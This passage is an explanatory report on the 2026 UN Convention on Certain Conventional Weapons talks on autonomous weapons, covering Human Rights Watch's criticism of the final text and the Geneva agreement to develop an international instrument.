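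Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the requirement of human control and judgement, but criticised the final version for dropping references to ethics, predictability and reliability. Omitting predictability matters on the conduct reading too, because a commander needs to know where a machine's errors cluster. The chair said that the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, which may partly make up for the omission.

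On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" for the mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee the month before.
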